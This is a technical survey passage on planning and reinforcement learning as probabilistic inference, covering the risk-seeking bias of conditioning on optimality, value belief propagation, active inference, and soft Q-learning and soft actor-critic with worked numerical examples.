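| Temperature $\alpha$ | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble | −8.95 | −8.41 | −2.30 | −0.23 |

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the value approaches that of the best outcome with nonzero probability, so a plan based on this limit relies on that outcome occurring, however unlikely it is.

Bellman's mining problem shows the same distortion. Digging both mines yields 90 kg in either order if the machine survives both digs, which has probability 0.45. With rewards in kilograms and $\alpha=1$, nearly all the weight falls on the outcomes in which it survives. The soft policy therefore starts with each mine about half the time, although the expected total yield is 54 kg when starting with Bonanza and 43.5 kg when starting with Anaconda.

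### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine repairs the recursion by allowing only the policy to change. The trajectory distribution must have the form

$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

with the real start and transition probabilities. We then look for the policy that brings $q$ closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution conditioned on success. Both distributions contain the factors $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$, so these cancel in the logarithm of their ratio. What remains is the maximum-entropy objective,

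$$\mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

Without the restriction, the conditioned transition probabilities would not cancel against the real ones, and the objective would keep a term for the difference.

To maximise it, we work backward, as on a tree. In state $s$, the policy should maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\Bigr].$$

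The policy has no influence on the average over $s'$ once it has chosen the action, so this average enters as an ordinary expected value. The solution is again the softmax of the Q-values, and $V$ is again their log-sum-exp, but now

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The only change is that a plain mean over chance outcomes replaces the logarithm of averaged exponentials. Training with the usual loss on sampled transitions also gives this version. The gamble now scores −9, and the agent takes it about once in 400 tries. Its expected reward plus entropy is −3.00. The policy from exact conditioning achieves only −6.37 in the real environment, although its recursion gives the starting state a value of −1.90.

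This repair is a case of variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to use with the closest member of a simpler family. As in the deterministic case, every policy falls short of the exact value by $\alpha$ times its divergence from the exact posterior. With random transitions, however, even the best policy leaves a gap (1.10 in the gamble), because a policy cannot change the transition probabilities.

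Variational methods usually accept a gap between the approximation and the exact posterior to make the calculation faster. Here the gap is deliberate, because the exact posterior changes the transition probabilities, which the agent can't control, while the approximation keeps them fixed. Levine concedes that this fix is "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from standard inference in graphical models. But optimising over policies makes it easy to add restrictions, such as representing the policy with a neural network or letting it depend on only part of the state.

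### Planning as its own kind of inference

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) argues that the trouble starts with the choice of inference problem. Researchers have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations, and none of the standard ones is planning.

Consider a driver who has to cross a river. The bridge is open with probability 0.6, and the driver learns whether it is open before choosing a route. Taking the bridge has an exponentiated reward of 1 if it is open and 0.1 if it is closed. The ferry has 0.5 in either case. There are at least five totals one might compute:

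- *Marginal inference* adds up the weights of all combinations of states and actions. It gives $0.6\times1.5+0.4\times0.6=1.14$.
- *Marginal inference with a uniform action prior* averages over the two routes, and gives 0.57.
- *MAP inference* (maximum a posteriori) finds the single most probable combination, as max-product does. This is an open bridge and a driver who takes it, with weight 0.60.
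- *Marginal MAP inference* finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over the states. Always taking the bridge gives $0.6+0.04=0.64$.
- *Planning inference* finds the best policy, which may react to the state. Taking the bridge when it is open and the ferry when it is closed gives $0.6+0.2=0.80$.

All five are maximisations over a distribution $q$ of states and actions. They share one part, the average under $q$ of the logarithm of the weight, and differ only in the entropy that they add to it:

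| Type of inference | Entropy term | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)$ | 1.14 |
| Planning | $H(s_1)+\sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ | 0.80 |
| Marginal MAP | $H(s_1)+\sum_t \bigl[H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)-H(a_t)\bigr]$ | 0.64 |
| MAP | 0 | 0.60 |
| Marginal, uniform prior over $n$ actions | $H(s_1)+\sum_t \bigl[H(s_{t+1},a_t\mid s_t)-\log n\bigr]$ | 0.57 |

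The planning term follows from writing the policy into the model as an explicit factor $\pi(a|s)$. The objective for marginal inference in that model contains the full entropy of $q$ plus the average of $\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$ under $q$. This average is largest when the policy equals $q$'s conditional distribution of actions given states, and its value is then $-H(a_t|s_t)$. Adding it to the full entropy leaves only the entropy of the next state given the current state and action.

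The order of the rows holds in general, except that the last two can change places. The rows differ only in their entropy terms, so we can compare those alone. Marginal inference exceeds planning by $\sum_t H(a_t|s_t)$, which is never negative. Planning exceeds marginal MAP by $\sum_t[H(a_t)-H(a_t|s_t)]$, the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state. Marginal MAP therefore penalizes a plan for actions that depend on the state, and its optimum is a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

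Among the standard types of inference that never overestimate the value of planning, marginal MAP gives the closest estimate but is the hardest to compute. Finding the best fixed sequence of actions is NP-hard even when the factor graph is a tree, whereas dynamic programming finds the best policy in time proportional to the number of steps.

With deterministic transitions and a known start, MAP, marginal MAP and planning give the same value, because there are no random outcomes to react to. If the bridge is certainly open, all three give 1, while marginal inference still gives 1.5, or 0.75 with the uniform prior. Marginal inference can still choose well in this setting. If every trajectory has a weight of 1 for reaching the goal or 0 for missing it, every sequence with nonzero posterior probability reaches the goal.

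### Value belief propagation

The planning entropy leads to a message-passing algorithm that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call value belief propagation. On a plain MDP with a single reward at the end, its backward messages are

$$m(s_T)=e^{R(s_T)},\qquad m(s_t)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_t,a)\,m(s').$$

Sum-product sums over both actions and random outcomes, and max-product takes the maximum over both. Value belief propagation takes the maximum over actions and sums over random outcomes, as the Bellman equation does. A forward pass then computes how likely each state is under the best policy. One sweep in each direction solves the problem exactly. In the bridge example, the backward messages are 1 for an open bridge and 0.5 for a closed one, and their probability-weighted average is 0.80.

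Taking the maximum over actions does not remove the preference for gambles. With exponentiated rewards, the algorithm maximises $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{R}]$ under the real dynamics, so the agent is risk-seeking even though it uses the correct probabilities. By this measure, the gamble is still worth −2.30, against −3 for the alternative.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues control this with a risk parameter $\lambda$, replacing the objective by $\tfrac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero it becomes the ordinary expected reward. Adding the policy's entropy with weight $\alpha$ gives one recursion that contains all the others:

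$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[e^{\lambda V(s')}\bigr],\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The correspondence with a variational problem holds only if $\alpha\lambda\le1$. When $\alpha\lambda=1$, the entropy term is the one for marginal inference, and as $\alpha\lambda$ falls to zero it becomes the one for planning.

| Position | $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
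|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference: condition on success | 1 | 1 | −2.30 | 0.67 |
| Constrained inference: fix the dynamics | toward 0 | 1 | −9 | 0.002 |
| Planning inference, exponentiated rewards | 1 | toward 0 | −2.30 | 1 |
| Planning inference, expected reward | toward 0 | toward 0 | −9 | 0 |

$\lambda$ sets how the agent values risk from random transitions, and $\alpha$ separately sets how random its actions are. The model with optimality variables links them by setting $\lambda=1/\alpha$, so lowering the temperature $\alpha$ makes the agent both greedier and more risk-seeking.

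The constraint that Levine imposes by hand also appears in this framework. For a general $q$, the objective is the expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the action entropy, minus $1/\lambda$ times the divergence between the transitions in $q$ and the real ones. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the penalty for any mismatch grows without bound, so the best $q$ has the real transitions. For maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with additive rewards, the constrained and distinct-inference positions therefore give identical backups and disagree mostly about what to call the calculation.

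The planning correction is older than the claim that planning is a distinct type. In *Variational Planning for Graph-based MDPs*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues had already subtracted the entropy of the decision given the state, using Liu and Ihler's variational treatment of decision diagrams, and proved the result equivalent to value iteration. They also avoided exponentiated rewards by adding a "selector" variable that picks which of several rewards to count, so that summing over it adds the rewards up. Their recursion therefore averages ordinary values over chance, and an agent that uses it would refuse the gamble.

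### Problems with many state variables

On a small MDP, none of this improves on ordinary dynamic programming. Message passing helps when the state consists of many variables. Suppose an administrator looks after 20 computers, each working or broken, and at each step can restart one of them or do nothing. There are about a million joint states, and a full table of transition probabilities would have about 23 trillion entries. If each computer's next condition depends only on the action and the present conditions of two computers, the local tables have 3,360 entries in total.

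Researchers call such a problem a factored MDP. Its factor graph has loops because computers that influence each other are connected through several paths. Exact messages would again range over all million states, so Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues make the same approximation as belief propagation on loopy graphs. They keep one small distribution for each factor, require neighbouring distributions to agree only on the variables they share, and approximate the total entropy from these local distributions.

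The local version must also correct for variables that come out of one time step separately but may be correlated when they enter the next factor together. The algorithm subtracts their mutual information, which makes the optimisation non-concave, so messages may fail to converge or may settle at a poor solution. In practice, this is handled by averaging the logarithms of each new message and the old one, and by starting with ordinary belief propagation and moving gradually toward the planning version. In the experiments, runs that converged tended to give better solutions.

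Leaving out the mutual information makes the problem concave, so it has no poor local optima. Its optimal value is an upper bound on what the best policy can achieve, so search algorithms can use it as an optimistic estimate. In the limit of expected reward, the problem is a linear program.

Determinization in hindsight is an older planning technique that draws all the random outcomes in advance, finds the best plan for each draw as if the agent had known it, and averages the results. In the gamble, an agent with this foresight would gamble only when lucky, for an average of $0.1\times0+0.9\times(-3)=-2.7$, which no real policy can reach. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use the same framework to derive an upper bound on the hindsight value, and prove that for exponentiated rewards their own concave bound is never looser.

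### Tests by degree of randomness

The theory implies that the choice of inference should matter more as transitions become more random. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on 5,000 synthetic factored MDPs with binary variables, two actions and four time steps. The only reward was 1 if a particular variable ended in the right state. With this reward, maximising $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]$ is the same as maximising the probability of success, so the risk parameter does not affect which policy is best. The problems were small enough to compute the exact answer for every type of inference.

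In this comparison, randomness is the average entropy of the transitions, scaled so that 0 means deterministic and 1 means uniformly random. At high randomness, value belief propagation was better than every other type of inference at estimating the achievable value and choosing the next action, even though it was approximate and the others included exact marginal MAP. At low randomness, exact MAP and marginal MAP were better, because all three types then have nearly the same objective and only the approximation error of the message passing remains.

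A second test used six domains from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, each with ten 40-step problems. It followed the set-up of *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (Wu and Khardon, 2022), which compared belief propagation with mean-field methods for approximate inference. Mean-field methods treat all variables as independent. Belief propagation did significantly better than standard mean-field inference. Wu and Khardon represented rewards as probabilities proportional to the rewards themselves, which avoids the optimism caused by exponentiating them, but they considered only plans whose actions do not depend on the state. They say most earlier work on planning as inference has the same limitation.

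In four of the six domains, transitions are nearly deterministic, with randomness below 0.05, and value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods. In the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, average randomness is 0.18 and 0.23, and value belief propagation had a significant advantage over SOGBOFA-LC, an approximate marginal-MAP planner whose family of methods finished second in the 2018 competition. Value belief propagation matched the best method in each domain. None of the six is as random as the synthetic problems where it dominated, so the competition results support the theory only over a limited range of randomness.

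The approximations may also limit these planners. Every method ran with look-aheads of four and nine steps, and the comparison kept its higher score on each problem, because looking further ahead sometimes made the estimates worse. Looking further ahead would not normally make an exact planner's estimates worse.

The third test isolated the ability to react. An agent moves among six positions and receives a reward only if it is at position 0, the goal, after the last step. Whenever it is at the goal, its next action sends it to a random other position. A dial from 0 to 5 sets how much control the agent has. With the dial at 5, every move goes where the agent intends, but the right move depends on where the agent is. With the dial at 0, every move leads to the goal. The reward is 1 if the dial is at 5 and 0.33 at any lower setting. Turning the dial also moves the agent to a random position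 other than the goal.

The best policy leaves the dial at 5, waits, and on the last step makes whichever move leads to the goal from its current position. Value belief propagation did this and received 1. An idealised version of SOGBOFA-LC spent the first five actions turning the dial down to 0, and received 0.33. It had to compare fixed sequences of actions, and a plan that leaves the dial at 5, waits and fixes the last move in advance succeeds only one time in five.

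The marginal-MAP planner made this mistake even though it replanned at every step. Its calculations ignored its ability to react later, so it gave up reward to make reacting unnecessary. A perfect MAP planner received about 0.13. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built the problem to expose this weakness, and note that more positions and a longer horizon would make the gap arbitrarily large. The example shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

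### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent as choosing actions that minimise its expected free energy. Expected free energy is lower when the agent expects outcomes it prefers, and when it expects to learn something. Several recent papers bring the theory into the same framework of entropy terms.

*A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2025) first showed what optimistic planning does in practice. In its grid world, the shortest route to the goal crosses cells where the agent may slip into a trap, while a longer route is safe. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the trap. An agent that conditioned on reaching the goal took the short route and averaged a reward of 0.22 over 100 episodes. An agent that minimised expected free energy always took the safe route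 and received 1. The comparison doesn't show which part of the method made the difference, because it didn't include an agent with expected-value backups, which would also have a reason to avoid the trap.

Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, then added active inference to the table of inference types, with entropy terms for the agent's observations as well as its states. They also derived a message-passing scheme, but could not say what function some of the nodes in its factor graph compute. The computation the scheme requires grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for planning inference. They consider it misleading to state this kind of complexity only in terms of the number of variables.

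A working algorithm followed in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026), which showed that active inference needs the planning correction in addition to its own information-seeking terms. The algorithm multiplies each transition factor by the current estimate of the policy, runs belief propagation, replaces the estimate with the result and repeats. In the bridge example with the bridge open, the weights are 1 for the bridge and 0.5 for the ferry. Starting from equal probabilities, the chance of taking the bridge rises to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.89, and approaches 1. Repeated sum-product thus approaches the maximum used in value belief propagation.

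Nuijten and colleagues say that the objective with this correction equals expected reward. That is right only if the transitions in $q$ match the real ones. If they are free to differ, a KL term remains, and the gamble from the start of this section still scores −2.30.

They tested the ingredients separately in three grid worlds where the layout is unknown, with 1,000 episodes for each entry:

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
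|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Value belief propagation | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With a term for uncertain transitions | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| With information-seeking terms as well | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The planning correction alone made little difference. In RockSample, an agent can inspect rocks of unknown quality, collect them for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a guaranteed reward of 1. Every method except the full one left at once. Their plans allowed later actions to depend on the agent's state but not on what an inspection might reveal, so inspecting had no value in those plans. The full method inspected rocks and collected 98.7% of the good ones.

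Choosing the right inference for a known environment therefore does not determine how to act in an unknown one. The information-seeking version is also harder to run because its entropy terms oppose each other, the usual convergence guarantees of belief propagation do not apply, and the damping strength must be tuned for each environment.

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, return to the soft Bellman recursion with fixed dynamics. They show that when the agent's model is fixed, minimising expected free energy is a convex problem over the probabilities of visiting each state and action. This problem has no ordinary value function because the objective rewards spreading visits over many states, so the bonus for reaching a state depends on how often the policy already visits it.

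Their algorithm handles this by repeating two passes. The forward pass computes how often the current policy visits each state, which gives a temporary reward that is higher for rarely visited states. The backward pass then applies the soft recursion with expected-value backups, using the current policy as the action prior. After $K$ rounds, the error is at most proportional to $1/K$. This guarantee covers planning in a fixed model. If the agent also refits its model to data gathered by its own policy, each new policy changes the planning problem for the next round.

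## Learning the messages from samples with soft Q-learning

An exact backward sweep needs the transition probabilities and must visit every state. Soft Q-learning learns the same messages from observed steps, as Watkins's Q-learning does for ordinary values. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that uses neural networks. Most of its predecessors, such as Z-learning and G-learning, stored values in tables or allowed only simple kinds of policy.

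### The learning loop

The learner has a network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ with parameters $\theta$, and an older copy of it with parameters $\bar\theta$. While the agent acts, every transition $(s,a,r,s')$ goes into a replay memory, a store of past experience. Learning repeats four steps:

1. Draw a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ at random from the replay memory.
2. Use the older copy to compute a target, $y=r+\gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_b e^{Q_{\bar\theta}(s',b)/\alpha}$. If the episode ends at $s'$, the target is just $r$.
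3. Take a gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac12(Q_\theta(s,a)-y)^2$, treating $y$ as a constant: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(Q_\theta(s,a)-y)\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$.
4. Refresh the older copy, either by replacing it with $\theta$ at intervals or by moving it a small fraction of the way toward $\theta$ after every step.

If $Q$ is a table, the third step is Watkins's rule with log-sum-exp in place of the maximum.

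With deterministic transitions and no discount, the target $y$ is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of one backward message, which is the reward factor for the step times the message from the next state. A belief propagation sweep computes this message for every state and action in order and stores each result in full. The loop computes it only for the state and action in the sampled transition, and moves the stored value a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward $y$. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues damped their messages in the same way. With random transitions, the partial step also averages over the outcomes of the same action.

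Haarnoja and colleagues proved that an idealised procedure, which applies the exact backup to all states and actions at once, converges to the soft-optimal values. If every next-state Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of its soft-optimal value, their log-sum-exp is also within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value, and discounting multiplies this bound by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce the largest error to 1% of its initial size.

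### Root first or leaves first

The order of the updates affects how fast the values become correct. The four-end-point example has six entries to learn, two for the first move and four for the second. Here they all start at 0, $\alpha$ and the step size are both 1, and each target uses the latest values instead of an older copy.

Suppose we update the root first. The targets for going left and going right are both $0+\log(e^0+e^0)=0.693$, because all four later entries are still 0. We then update the entries for the second moves, which sets them to their rewards, their correct values. After this sweep the agent chooses between up and down with the correct probabilities, but it still chooses left and right with equal probability. The root entries reach their correct values, −0.223 and 0, only in a second sweep.

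If we update the second moves first, the root updates already use the correct rewards, and one sweep gives −0.223 and 0. Belief propagation passes messages in the same order, from the leaves inward.

In a tree of $d$ moves, each root-first sweep corrects one more layer, so it takes $d$ sweeps to correct the root. With two actions at each move and no reward before the last move, both root entries equal $k\log 2$ after $k < d$ sweeps, which reflects only the number of available options. In a tree of ten moves, they equal 6.24 after nine sweeps, and the tenth sweep corrects them. A single leaves-first sweep corrects all 2,046 entries.

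Random sampling from the replay memory is slower than either fixed order. In the four-end-point example, leaves-first order needs 6 updates and root-first order needs 8. Picking one of the six entries at random each time takes about 20 updates on average before all of them are correct.

The order matters less with a smaller step size. At $\eta=0.1$, after fifty sweeps, the value of going left is too high by 0.022 in leaves-first order and by 0.024 in root-first order. Each entry is a running average of old targets, and the values in those targets are on average nine sweeps old in leaves-first order and ten in root-first order. Random transitions require small steps, because a step size of 1 would keep only the latest outcome.

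*Topological Experience Replay* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the reverse order on problems where the state is an image. It cites a proof that this order is best when no path returns to an earlier state. A learner usually doesn't know which states lead to a given one, so the method joins stored episodes into a graph wherever two of them pass through the same state, and works backward from the final states. Replaying single episodes in reverse can miss some of the states that lead to a given one. In the paper's example, reversing an episode that visits A, E, B, D and G never updates C, which also leads to D. Working backward through the graph still misses transitions with no recorded route to a final state, so a different rule selects part of each batch. On grid mazes and box-pushing puzzles, the method needed less experience than several other ways of sampling from the memory.

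*ReversedQ* (Miskala-Dinç and Prins, 2026) is a cleaner test of order alone. It takes an existing table-based Q-learning method with a hard maximum and makes it work backward through each episode once the episode ends. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, the score on a chain of 20 states rose from 21.8 to 43.9. On a combination-lock problem it rose from 9.5 to 21.6, but the 95% confidence intervals, ±11 and ±16, overlap. Reversing the order may also require other changes. According to *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022), an earlier method called episodic backward update also changed the learning target so that reverse replay would work well.

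### Holding the target still

The loop uses a semi-gradient step, which treats the target as a constant even though it depends on the network. A full gradient step would also move the target toward the prediction.

In the first root-first update of the example, the value of going left is 0 and its target is 0.693. A full gradient step raises the value of going left by $0.693\eta$, but it also lowers the values of up and down by $0.347\eta$ each, although the agent has learned nothing about them. This correction moves from the root toward the leaves, while information about rewards has to move from the leaves toward the root.

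In a deterministic problem the full gradient can still reach the right values, because they make every mismatch zero. With random transitions, some mismatches remain even at the right values. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10, and the episode ends after one further step that collects the reward. Minimising the squared mismatch over both steps with the full gradient gives the two states values of −2.5 and −7.5, because it pulls each of them toward the average. The semi-gradient gives the correct values, which are 0 and −10 for the states and −5 for the action.

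The semi-gradient does not follow the slope of any fixed loss, and with a neural network it can diverge. The older copy, or target network, makes the problem an ordinary regression until the next refresh. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) writes the soft Q-learning loss with separate parameters for the target and the prediction, and minimises over the prediction parameters while the target parameters stay frozen. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, describe the training between two refreshes as approximately one soft Bellman backup.

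A frozen copy therefore removes the advantage of a good update order. Until the first refresh, every target in the four-end-point example uses the initial zeros, so both root entries are trained toward 0.693 in any order. Training after the refresh corrects them. In a tree of $d$ moves, the last reward affects the targets for the first move only after $d-1$ refreshes. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), which trains a network on recorded experience to choose actions, refreshes its copy every 100 updates. In a ten-move problem with that schedule, the last reward would take 900 updates to reach the first move's targets. During training, the copy also requires memory for a second set of parameters and an extra forward pass for each batch.

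Gradual refreshing replaces $\bar\theta$ with $(1-\tau)\bar\theta+\tau\theta$ after every update. With $\tau=0.005$, the copy lags the network by about 200 updates on average. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) analyses both kinds of refresh for Q-functions that are weighted sums of fixed features. If $\tau=0$, the copy never changes, so the network and its copy can't converge together. If $\tau=1$, the copy matches the network after every update, which is the same as learning without a separate target.

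### The loss selects the recursion

When transitions are random, the same state and action produce different targets, and training moves toward the number that minimises the average loss. For the squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q-y)^2\bigr]=(Q-\mathbb{E}[y])^2+\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

The variance does not depend on $Q$, so the minimum is at the mean of the targets. Regressing $Q$ on $r+V(s')$ therefore learns the expected-value backup, which holds the dynamics fixed. In the earlier gamble, the targets are 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9, so the learned value is −9. The average squared error at this correct value is 9, so the values can be correct even if the loss stops falling well above zero.

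Regressing $e^{Q}$ on $e^{r+V(s')}$ gives the other recursion. The mean of the exponentiated targets is 0.10004, and its logarithm is −2.30, which is the value obtained by conditioning on success. Two learners with the same data, network and temperature would therefore choose differently between the gamble and a sure −3. Regressing $e^{\lambda Q}$ on $e^{\lambda(r+V(s'))}$ gives the recursion with risk parameter $\lambda$.

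The exponential version is also harder to learn. Its answer depends almost entirely on the lucky outcome, but 35% of samples of ten gambles contain no lucky outcome and so give an estimate of −10. Its gradients can also be extremely small. If the current value is −10 and the target is −9, the slope of the ordinary loss is −1, while the slope of the exponential loss with respect to $Q$ is about $-3.5\times10^{-9}$.

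Todorov's Z-learning does average exponentials. It is the right choice in his linearly solvable problems, where nothing random is outside the controller's control.

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two ways to obtain the messages. One computes them recursively, which on a tree-structured MDP is exactly belief propagation. The other, amortised inference, uses bootstrapped gradient descent to train a function that returns the Q-value of any state and action directly. The paper's recursion averages exponentials over the next state, and its formula for training the function takes the logarithm of an average. A learner that sees one next state at a time cannot compute that average before taking the logarithm. If it uses the sampled value instead, it learns the expected-value backup.

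### Continuous actions and soft actor-critic

With a small set of actions, one Q-network is enough, because its outputs determine both the soft value and the policy. Levine notes that one can also train a separate network for $V$ and stagger or damp the updates of the two networks, which has a similar benefit to using a target network.

If the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the sum over actions becomes an integral. Haarnoja and colleagues estimated it in 2017 by drawing $M$ actions from some distribution $q$:

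$$V(s)\approx\alpha\log\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{Q(s,a_j)/\alpha}}{q(a_j)}.$$

The bias of the estimate depends on $q$. In the four-end-point example, the correct value after going left is $\log 0.8=-0.223$. One action drawn from a uniform $q$ gives either $\log(0.6/0.5)=0.182$ or $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.916$, which average $-0.367$. Two draws average $-0.295$, and the bias goes to zero as the number of draws grows. If $q$ is the soft policy, which goes up with probability 0.75, both actions give exactly $\log 0.8$, because $0.6/0.75$ and $0.2/0.25$ are both 0.8.

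An agent with continuous actions also needs a way to sample from the soft policy. The 2017 method trains a second network that turns random noise into actions. Its training signal moves the actions toward higher Q-values and also pushes them away from each other. Without that push, the network would find a single best action, much like deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an older method for continuous control. In a test with four equally good goals, soft Q-learning learned routes to all four, while DDPG settled on one at random. In a maze with two similar-looking passages, one of them blocked, every soft Q-learning run found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs.

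Soft actor-critic relies on the fact that a single draw from the soft policy can be enough. The method, introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), trains a policy network $\pi$ (the actor) alongside the Q-network (the critic). With one action $a'$ drawn from $\pi$ in the next state, the estimate above becomes $Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')$, so the target is

$$y=r+\gamma\bigl[Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\bigr].$$

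If the policy is exactly the softmax of the Q-values, this estimate is correct whichever action is sampled. Otherwise its average is too low by $\alpha$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the softmax (0.144 for a coin toss after going left), and the critic measures the value of the current policy instead of the best one. The method's other step moves the policy toward the softmax of the new Q-values, which raises that value. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) proved that, with finitely many actions, alternating exact versions of the two steps leads to the best policy in the chosen family. They see this as an advantage over soft Q-learning, whose convergence depends on how well the sampling network imitates the softmax.

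This version of soft actor-critic uses two Q-networks and takes the smaller value to counter an upward bias. It leaves out the original's separate $V$ network, which turned out to be unnecessary. It also adjusts the temperature during training, raising $\alpha$ when the policy's entropy is below a chosen level and lowering it when the entropy is above. In simulated control tasks with five runs each, soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than soft actor-critic and with lower final scores. A four-legged robot also learned to walk using soft actor-critic, with about two hours of real-world practice.

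### Longer targets and path consistency learning

One-step targets move information back by one step per update. Multi-step targets are faster, but ordinary Q-learning has trouble with them. In the four-end-point example, the ordinary value of the start is −0.511, which the agent collects by going left and then up. If it goes left and then down, it collects −1.609. A two-step target from this episode would lower the value of going left, even though the agent could have gone up.

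Soft values satisfy an equation that holds along every path. Since $V(s)=Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$ for any action, we can apply this repeatedly. With deterministic transitions,

$$V(s_1)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\gamma^{i-1}\bigl[r_i-\alpha\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\bigr]+\gamma^{d}V(s_{d+1}).$$

In the example, $V$ at the start is 0.588. Going left has probability 0.444, which contributes $-\log 0.444=0.811$. Going up next adds a reward of −0.511 and a negative log probability of 0.288, while going down adds −1.609 and 1.386. Both pairs sum to −0.223 because the lower probability of going down exactly offsets its lower reward, so either path totals 0.588.

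In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) proved this equation and its converse, that a policy and value function are soft-optimal if they satisfy the one-step version for every state and action. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, reduces the squared difference between the equation's two sides over stretches of recorded episodes. It can learn from old experience as well as new because the equation holds for any sequence of actions. A single Q-network can also represent both the policy and the values, and with stretches of one step this gives a form of soft Q-learning. The method did better than strong actor-critic and Q-learning methods on several benchmarks.

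Path consistency learning uses the full gradient, so it changes the values at both ends of a stretch. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that in stochastic environments the sampled loss is a biased estimate of the true one. The same bias pulled the values of 0 and −10 together in the earlier example.

### Full returns

A target can also cover the whole rest of the episode, in which case it contains no learned value. Suppose all Q-values in the four-end-point example are 0 and the agent picks each move by a coin toss. The full-return target for going left is either $-0.511+0.693=0.182$ or $-1.609+0.693=-0.916$, which average −0.367, and the target for going right is always 0. With these targets the learner can rank the two first moves correctly from the first batch of episodes, while one-step targets from the same starting point are 0.693 for both moves.

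These returns measure the current policy, so they become outdated as soon as the policy improves. They are also noisier, since each target contains the randomness of every later step. One-step targets can reuse old transitions because the log-sum-exp is taken over all the next actions, regardless of which one the agent took. Targets of intermediate length are a compromise. Schulman and colleagues give one that uses several observed rewards, with an entropy term for each step, followed by a learned value.

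Reinforcement learning for language models more commonly uses full returns. According to *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), most algorithms use a learned value function only as a baseline to subtract from observed rewards. When a model produces many answers to the same question, their average reward estimates the value of the starting point without a learned function.

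### The link to policy gradients

Policy gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly, without learning Q-values. Schulman and colleagues showed that soft Q-learning makes the same change to the policy and also updates the value of each state, $V(s)$. It does both because $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$, so the Q-values in a state determine both its value and the policy's preferences among the actions.

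When both Q-values at the second move after going left are 0, the agent chooses up or down with equal probability. The average gradient step then lowers the value of up by $0.255\eta$ and the value of down by $0.805\eta$. This step is the sum of two changes. The first lowers both values by $0.530\eta$, because the soft value, 0.693, is too high. The second raises up by $0.275\eta$ and lowers down by the same amount, which is the step a policy gradient method would take on reward plus entropy. The second change matches the policy gradient step only if the agent draws its actions from the current soft policy.

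This may explain why Q-learning often works despite very inaccurate Q-values, since an error that shifts all the values in a state by the same amount doesn't change the policy. Schulman and colleagues built a soft Q-learning method without a target network that closely matched the learning behaviour of A3C, a policy gradient method, on Atari games.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes soft Q-learning as the basis of many popular algorithms and stresses that replay memories and target networks are important for making these algorithms work. Recent papers apply the soft equations to new problems.

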